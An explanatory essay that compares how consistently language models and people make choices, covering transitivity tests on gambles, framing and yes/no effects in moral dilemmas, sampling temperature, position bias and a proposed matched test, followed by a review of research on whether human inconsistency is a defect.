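*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of gambles from experiments on people, three of them based on Tversky's. Each model chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, as Tversky's students had, and each gamble came first half the time. The researchers repeated this with six ways of writing the chances and prizes, then tested whether the choices fit weak stochastic transitivity and whether they fit a mixture of rankings.

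Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against a model of transitive choice. Ten of the 11 were tests of the mixture of rankings, which therefore failed about 3% of its 300 tests. In Regenwetter and colleagues' study of students, 2 of 54 results (4%) significantly violated the limits for such a mixture. The two studies used different statistical methods, but on this evidence the Llama models were about as transitive as people.

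Song and colleagues matched the gambles and the number of answers, but they had no human participants of their own. They also printed the chances as fractions or percentages, which made small differences easier to see than on Tversky's discs.

The models also had to answer immediately, in a single piece of text. Many current models reason first, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models' choices between gambles followed expected value more closely when reasoning was switched on. Reasoning should therefore reduce circular choices caused by noise, but Song and colleagues' figures can't show by how much.

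### Moral dilemmas turned around

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with three groups of 285, 474 and 491 people. The researchers reworded dilemmas so that the same decision could mean either acting or doing nothing, and either a "yes" or a "no". In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One wording is "Do you leave the call to help?" and the other is "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" Anyone who answers "no" to both has made two opposite decisions.

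People's decisions on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" versions. The gap for the four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models also had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. People chose to help others about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

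People and models faced the same dilemmas, but the models had to imitate a person's decision or give advice, which differs slightly from a participant's task. As with the disease problem, the 4.6 points are a net difference, not the rate at which individuals contradicted themselves.

Chatbot training may be partly responsible. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a version of Llama 3.1 without this training did not show the two biases. Moore and colleagues likewise found that base models were generally more consistent than chat models, and all 11 failures in Song and colleagues' tests came from chat-tuned models.

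Newer models are still sensitive to the words "yes" and "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, asking both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the same course of action 91 percentage points less often when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". About 70 of those points came from the word itself and 21 from its position on the page. Huang had fewer usable answers for this model than planned.

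Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's gap by about 70 points, and Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects of any kind at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6-Luna's gap was only eight points, even without reasoning, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model strongly tended to agree with whatever the question proposed. Huang did not test any people, so the claim that models are more sensitive than people still depends on the 2025 human figures.

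Omission bias varies even more between models. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first question was whether to have the friend do it, and the second was whether to stop the friend, who was about to do it anyway. A model showed omission bias if it answered "no" to both.

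The rate of omission bias ranged from 6% to 55%, and larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. The rate fell from 55% in the smaller Gemma 3 model to 30% in the larger one, and from 49% to 11% in Llama 3.1. Someone flipping a coin would have a rate of 25%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, at 6%, but it also chose to act in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas, so it contradicted itself in 29% of them.

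These rates are not directly comparable with Cheung and colleagues' results. Lee and colleagues picked dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and the average rate was 30% on these but about 17% on a random selection from the full pool. They also had no human participants. Because doing nothing always meant saying "no", a model that tends to say "no" would appear to have omission bias.

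### What people remember

Participants in Moore and colleagues' study saw every rewording of a question within a few minutes, so they could remember an earlier answer and repeat it. A model that sees each rewording in a new conversation cannot do this. Memory probably made the participants look more consistent, but recording their answers as plain yes or no made them look less consistent, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

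Researchers can leave more time between questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Not all of the other 32% were reversals, because people could also say that two replies were about the same. Three days will weaken people's memory of their first choices but not remove it.

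Alternatively, researchers can put all the questions to the model in one conversation, which gives it a better record of its earlier answers than most people would have from memory. Testing the model with and without that record would show how much its consistency depends on it.

### How much randomness to allow

The temperature setting partly determines how often a model changes its answer. When a model chooses between two one-letter answers, its odds equal the odds at a temperature of 1, raised to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. If the odds are 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they become 16 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and 2 to 1 at a temperature of 2.

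| Temperature | Chance of the more likely answer | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 11% |
| 1 | 80% | 32% |
| 2 | 67% | 44% |

Spicer's participants changed their choice on 19% of repeated gambles. This model would appear more consistent than those participants at a sampling temperature of 0.5 and less consistent at 1, even though what it had learned would be the same at both temperatures.

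People have no temperature setting for the model to match. At temperature 0, the test would compare the model's single most likely answer with people's ordinary, variable ones. That setting also doesn't reliably remove variation. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that models running on companies' servers still gave somewhat different answers from one run to the next.

Using the same temperature for every model doesn't make their answers equally variable. Huang set it to 1 for all models, but some switched abruptly from one verdict to the other as their rating of an action passed the midpoint, while others gave mixed verdicts across a wide range of ratings.

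*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used the models' ordinary websites to give ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same dilemmas, options and rating scale as people. This is usually the most useful setting to test because it shows how the products behave in practice. However, the researchers did not control the temperature, so they can't tell how much it contributed to any variation.

### Probabilities and single answers

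Suppose that Nora and a model would each support legal euthanasia 70% of the time, however someone worded the question. A researcher who reads the model's probabilities finds 70% for all five wordings, and so no inconsistency. But if Nora answers the five versions independently, the chance that all her answers match is

0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 17%

She would therefore look inconsistent 83% of the time, although she and the model have exactly the same tendencies.

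A model can also look less consistent when judged by its probabilities than by its answers. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, the commercial model that sorts text into categories, on choices described as gains or losses. The loss wording raised its average probability for the risky option by 34 percentage points, about as much as the wording of the disease problem changes people's choices. But Jev still chose the sure option in 485 of 500 answers about losses, so its choices moved towards risk by at most three points. An edited version of the problem moved the probabilities 11 points the other way.

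Jev can therefore have a framing effect as large as people's or almost none, depending on whether the researcher records its choices or its probabilities. The human figures are based on choices, so the model's choices are the closest comparison. Its probabilities can still reveal a shift too small to change its answer.

### Habits that look like consistency

A chooser who always picks the first option will never switch if the options stay in the same order, will switch 50% of the time if the order is random each time, and will switch 100% of the time if the researcher reverses the order. None of these rates reflects the chooser's preferences.

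Averaging over both orders does not solve the problem, because a model that always takes the first option still fits a mixture of rankings. By a rough calculation, such a model in Song and colleagues' experiment would have produced evidence of about 19 to 1 for the mixture over an unrestricted statistical model, far above the required 3.16. Moore and colleagues found that small models such as Llama 2 7B favoured options by position, so some of the transitive results may have come from models that were barely comparing the gambles. Position bias could also explain why only the chat-tuned models failed.

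A habit of saying "no" can go undetected in the same way. Moore and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reword each question without changing the answer, so a model that always said "no" would look perfectly consistent. Cheung and colleagues reversed the questions, so the same habit would produce contradictions. GPT-4o could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second without changing its behaviour.

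Labels matter as well. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgments, and concluded that some earlier findings about those judgments do not hold up. So does order, which affected most of the results in *Do large language models rank moral values?*

One remedy is to let models answer in their own words. When Huang did this and had another model classify the replies, 97.5% contained a clear decision. The decisions also agreed well with the models' ratings of the same actions, which suggests that much of the inconsistency came from forcing the models to answer "yes" or "no".

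### A matched test, step by step

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, includes guidance on human baselines. Under the standard, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests, and justify using a different summary statistic for people. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why.

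The same guidance applies to tests of consistency. Suppose a transplant network wants to know whether a model is more consistent than the network's surgeons at choosing which of two patients should get a kidney.

1. **Write the questions.** The researchers describe 20 sets of three fictional patients, which gives 60 pairs. Other surgeons help them include both easy and hard choices. A few extra pairs, in which one patient has the stronger case on every count, help to reveal guessing and fixed habits.
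2. **Test the surgeons.** Each surgeon picks one patient from every pair, then does so again a week later with the pairs in a new order. The two patients keep their positions in half the pairs and swap in the other half.
3. **Test the model.** For each surgeon, the model does a matching run with the same text, question order and patient positions. It gives one answer per question, at the temperature and with the reasoning setting that the network would use in practice.
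4. **Vary its memory.** The researchers do one set of runs with every question in a new conversation, and another with both sessions in a single conversation.
5. **Score everyone alike.** They calculate a switching rate for pairs that kept their positions, another for pairs that swapped, and the share of triads that are circular. They use single answers for the surgeons and the model, without taking majorities or reading probabilities.
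6. **Check the circles against noise.** *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for models' choices between films, by comparing their circles with those from coin flips and from simulated choices based on one fitted ranking. The same simulations would work for the surgeons.

The researchers should report the spread of the surgeons' scores as well as the average. If the model switches on 12% of repeated pairs and the surgeons average 18%, the model could still be less consistent than most of them.

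| Surgeons' switching rates | Average | Surgeons more consistent than the model |
|---|---|---|
| All at 18% | 18% | None |
| 70% of surgeons at 6%, 30% at 46% | 18% | 70% |

Chance will widen the spread of measured scores. Only 30 pairs keep their positions, so even if every surgeon had a true switching rate of 18%, most measured rates would fall between about 7% and 33%. The model's runs all come from the same model and differ mainly by chance, so their spread can serve as a baseline. If the surgeons' scores are much more spread out than the model's, the surgeons probably differ in how consistent they are.

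## Whether human inconsistency is a defect

Suppose the transplant network finds in its test that the model changes its answers less often than the surgeons do. That counts in the model's favour only if the surgeons' switching was a fault. They may have had settled views about the patients and failed to act on them, or they may not have had settled views at all. Economists and psychologists have argued about these two possibilities for decades.

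### Finding out what you want

The economist Charles Plott defended the idea of settled preferences in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people choose erratically when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough practice and incentive they discover the preferences they already had. On this view, most inconsistent answers are mistakes caused by inexperience.

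Some of the evidence fits the hypothesis. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, the share of people who violated transitivity halved within a session, and people who had changed their answers usually preferred the later ones. But Sugden (2024) recalls in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that when he and his colleagues tested the hypothesis around the turn of the century, violations of expected utility theory often persisted despite repeated, paid practice. Ferreira and Gravel call the evidence mixed in *Revealing preference discovery*.

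People may learn only some of their tastes. *Preference Discovery* reports an online experiment in which people learned as the theory predicted, but made more errors than it implied. One visit will correct Nora if she wrongly expects to love the city, but if she wrongly expects to hate it, she may never go, and she could turn it down with perfect consistency for the rest of her life.

### Making up an answer when asked

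Paul Slovic, who had helped to discover preference reversals, took the opposite view. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he argues that people often construct a preference while answering the question. He quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks people's preferences are most like the third umpire's calls. The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson also argued that people build preferences to suit the task.

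The main evidence is that the format of a question affects the answer. In one experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between bets and also priced them. They reversed their preferences 41% of the time when the prizes were cash, but only 24% of the time when the prizes were non-cash, such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. People seem to give cash prizes extra weight when they answer in cash. If they had been reporting a value they already held, the kind of prize should have made little difference.

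Still, people who construct preferences don't have to start from nothing. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to where they had started within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. This suggests that people adjust their preferences to help them decide, but have fairly stable ones to return to.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

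Answers that people make up can still be very orderly, as Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. In one experiment, business students looked at products such as wine and computer equipment. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay.

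*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* reports that students with digits in the bottom fifth offered an average of $8.64 for a bottle of Côtes du Rhône, while those in the top fifth offered $27.91. The digits are effectively random, so the two groups should have liked wine equally. Yet students' later prices were consistent with their earlier ones, in that they offered more for noticeably better products.

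Suppose one student values three wines at $5, $10 and $15, and another values them at $15, $30 and $45. If both choose according to these values, neither will make circular choices, switch when offered the same choice again, or choose one wine while pricing another higher. But only the second student would pay $20 for the best bottle, because the students' Social Security numbers influenced their valuations. No test of transitivity could detect this influence, because each student follows a fixed ranking of wines and sums of money.

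The effect is well known, but its size is less certain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis ran similar experiments with ordinary goods and gambles, and reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had much weaker effects.

Arbitrary influences on moral choices also have limits. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants repeatedly chose which of two groups of hostages to save. The experimenters drew each group as the face of a die, with silhouettes of people inside the spots. In the first experiment, both groups always had the same number of people, but some participants saw the word "correct" whenever they saved the group with more spots. They learned this arbitrary rule and kept following it after the feedback stopped. In a second experiment, one group sometimes had more people in it. When the rule favoured the smaller group, participants preferred to break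 the rule and save more people.

### Does inconsistency cost anything?

According to the standard argument, inconsistency is a defect because other people can exploit it. Suppose Nora has a voucher for a week in the city, and her preferences really are circular, as her choices were on Monday. She pays a trader £10 to swap the city for the mountains, £10 to swap the mountains for the coast, and £10 to swap the coast for the city. She now has the voucher she started with and £30 less. If the trader can keep doing this, Nora is what economists call a money pump.

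Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that people lose money through inconsistent choices. They found 107 articles on the subject, but none showed a person repeatedly losing money because of circular choices among three or more options. They also searched 1,036 articles on preference reversals and found only four that tested whether reversals left people worse off.

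In those four studies, experimenters traded with participants to profit from their reversals, and the participants mostly learned to stop losing. In one, the reversal rate started at 33%, fell by half after three rounds, and was below 5% after the ninth. In another, a group that had made 55 reversals made one after three trades. In the one exception, participants reversed as often as before but lost 39% less on each reversal.

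Arkes and colleagues found almost no evidence that framing effects or menu dependence harm people. They then asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, but Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. They stress that this lack of evidence does not show that inconsistency is harmless. Many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to measure.

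Some evidence does link inconsistency to worse outcomes. Choi and colleagues found that Dutch households had more wealth when the person managing their finances made more consistent choices. This is a correlation, but lower wealth is the kind of real-world cost the search was meant to find.

Someone who thinks consistency matters can also reply that people avoid exploitation because they become consistent once inconsistency starts losing them money. The trading experiments support this, since participants did lose money at first. Slovic adds that he and Lichtenstein were able to use people who persisted in their reversals as money pumps. So people have a good reason to be consistent when someone can profit from their inconsistency, but that gives them much less reason to be consistent on a questionnaire.

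Inconsistency may cost a language model more money than it cost the people in these experiments, who learned from their losses within a few rounds. A model that receives each offer in a new conversation has no record of the earlier losses, so a trader could make the same profit from it every time.

Consistency also doesn't make people right. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer. According to Arkes and colleagues, the participants were 125 academics, almost all of them economists. The researchers checked whether each person's estimates were mathematically consistent and how close they were to the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The study measured beliefs rather than choices, but consistent choices can also serve a bad goal.

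### Good reasons to be inconsistent

Some choices look inconsistent only because the researcher's description of the options leaves out something that matters to the chooser. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest takes an apple when the basket holds two, but takes nothing when it holds only one, because he doesn't want to take the last apple. Adding an apple to the basket changes his preference between an apple and nothing, so his choice is menu-dependent. The inconsistency disappears if we describe the single apple as "the last apple".

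In one model, an animal looking for food in winter chooses between feeding sites that differ in how much food they provide and how dangerous they are. At some levels of energy reserves, the choices that give it the best chance of surviving are circular, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. This can happen because the site it turns down today may still be there as a fallback tomorrow, so the value of a site depends on which other site is offered with it.

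Inconsistency can also be a side effect of coping with noise. Tsetsos and colleagues propose that people compare options one feature at a time and give less weight to whichever option is worse on that feature. For example, someone choosing between two destinations might score both on each feature and halve the lower score before adding up the totals.

| | Weather | Food | Scenery | Total | Total after halving |
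|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Mountains | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The coast is better by one point, but halving increases the gap to four. If her final comparison has noise with a standard deviation of two points, halving raises her chance of correctly choosing the coast from 69% to 98%.

The disadvantage is that this method can produce circular preferences. Suppose three destinations have scores of (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). Each totals 6, but halving makes Nora prefer the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. This circle does her no harm because the destinations are equally good, but other errors leave her with a worse destination. If the coast scored only 2 for scenery, the mountains would be better by one point, and she would usually choose the coast anyway. The method is worth using only if it prevents more errors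 than it causes.

Howes and colleagues have made a similar argument about decoys. Suppose Nora is choosing between two gambles. She can rank their chances and prizes, but finds it hard to work out what each gamble is worth. The first has the better chance of winning and the second has the bigger prize. If chances and prizes are spread evenly, with prizes of up to £100, the better of two chances averages two in three and the smaller of two prizes averages £33, so the first gamble is worth about £22 on average. The second, with a one in three chance of £67, is worth the same. Nora is then offered a third gamble, which is worse than the first in both respects but has a better chance of winning than the second. The first gamble now ranks first of three for chance (three in four on average) and second for prize (£50), so it is worth £37.50 on average. The second ranks last for chance (one in four)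 and first for prize (£75), so it is worth only £18.75.

So Nora would be right to favour the first gamble if the three had been chosen at random. But in an experiment, the researcher chooses the decoy to make one gamble look good. A habit that helps people in ordinary life can therefore look like a defect in the laboratory.

### What people do when they see their own contradictions

We can also ask people whether they think their inconsistencies are mistakes. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people normally correct such inconsistencies once they notice them, but Sugden points out that they gave no evidence for this.

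Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested the idea with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants decided whether to let each of six rules make a choice for them. For example, if someone adopted transitivity and chose gamble A over B and B over C, the rule would automatically choose A over C for them. On average, about 85% of people adopted each rule. Only about 10% adopted rules that required the opposite, such as picking C over A, so people weren't just accepting whatever the researchers offered.

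The participants then chose between gambles the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Of those who had adopted transitivity, 43% violated it at least once. Across all six rules, people who had adopted a rule were no less likely to break it than people who had not. When someone broke a rule they had adopted, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, or keep both.

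| Rule broken | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Giving the same answer to a repeated question | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Taking a plainly better gamble | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |

Most people seem to have regarded circles and switches as mistakes, though the figures for these two rules come from only 41 and 52 conflicts. Strangely, people were least willing to correct the most obvious kind of error, taking a worse gamble. They may not have understood the explanation.

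Some people may also have changed their choices because they felt they should obey a rule they had picked. The few participants who had adopted one of the opposite rules changed their choices to fit it in 36% of the conflicts they resolved, compared with 79% for the sensible rules.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the experiment and got a very different result. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the sensible ones look more attractive, and used gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret. They also let everyone reconsider, including people who had never adopted the rule they broke.

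About 70% of the clearly classifiable violations were deliberate, meaning that the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. In the other 30%, the person accepted the rule and corrected their choices. The two experiments' results differ partly because they cover different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck's percentages include only those who had already said they wanted to follow the rule, and who therefore had the most reason to correct themselves.

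Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found good evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more demanding rules even when someone points them out. Two of the three papers therefore suggest that people usually want to correct circular choices, but Herweg and colleagues found the opposite with gambles that gave people a reason not to.

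People also try to make their moral judgments consistent. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, but people gave them different ratings 62% of the time. Everyone then rated the cases again. Some saw them one at a time, some saw each pair together, and some saw each pair together after being shown their first ratings and asked whether these were consistent.

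The researchers added up the gaps between each person's ratings for the five pairs, so a score of 0 means perfect consistency and 25 is the worst possible.

| How people saw the cases the second time | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| In pairs | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| In pairs, after a question about consistency | 5.3 | 2.8 |

Seeing the cases together made people more consistent, but asking them about consistency made no reliable further difference. The second time, people gave matching ratings to only 46% of the pairs they had rated differently at first, so many contradictions remained. Some people openly acknowledged their inconsistency but still didn't resolve it.

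Sometimes people can't say which of their answers they prefer. In an email to Sugden, Kahneman described informal observations of people who had given conflicting answers to the two versions of the disease problem. When they saw the conflict, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed to them to reflect what they really wanted better than the other.

Kahneman contrasted this with a question about going to the theatre. People who have lost a ticket are often unwilling to buy another, but those who have lost the same amount in cash usually still buy one. When he asked about the lost ticket first and then the lost cash, people often changed their minds and decided to buy in both cases. When he asked in the other order, they stuck with buying. They seemed to have a considered preference, which the ticket wording had obscured. The discovered-preference view therefore seems to fit the theatre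 question, while the constructed-preference view fits the disease problem better.

### Which human standard should a model meet?

A model's inconsistency can be compared with people's first answers, with their answers after reflection, or with an ideal. Suppose a model rates the five pairs of moral cases and has an inconsistency score of 4. It would be more consistent than people were at first (5.1), but less consistent than people who reconsidered the cases in pairs (3.0) and than the ideal (0).

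The right comparison depends on what the model is for. If it is standing in for people in a survey, it should score about 5. If it is giving moral advice, people's reconsidered answers are a better standard, because people are more likely to stand by them. A fair comparison would also show the model its own first ratings and let it revise them.

An inconsistency score of 0 is ideal only if the cases are equivalent, which people may reasonably dispute. A model could also score 0 without any judgment, by giving every action the same rating.

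A model that is more consistent than people are in their first answers doesn't necessarily have better values. Two people might each rate an action 2 in one case and 5 in an equivalent case. On reflection, one might settle on 2 for both cases and the other on 5. They would then be equally consistent but disagree about whether the action is wrong, and we couldn't tell from their consistency scores who is right.
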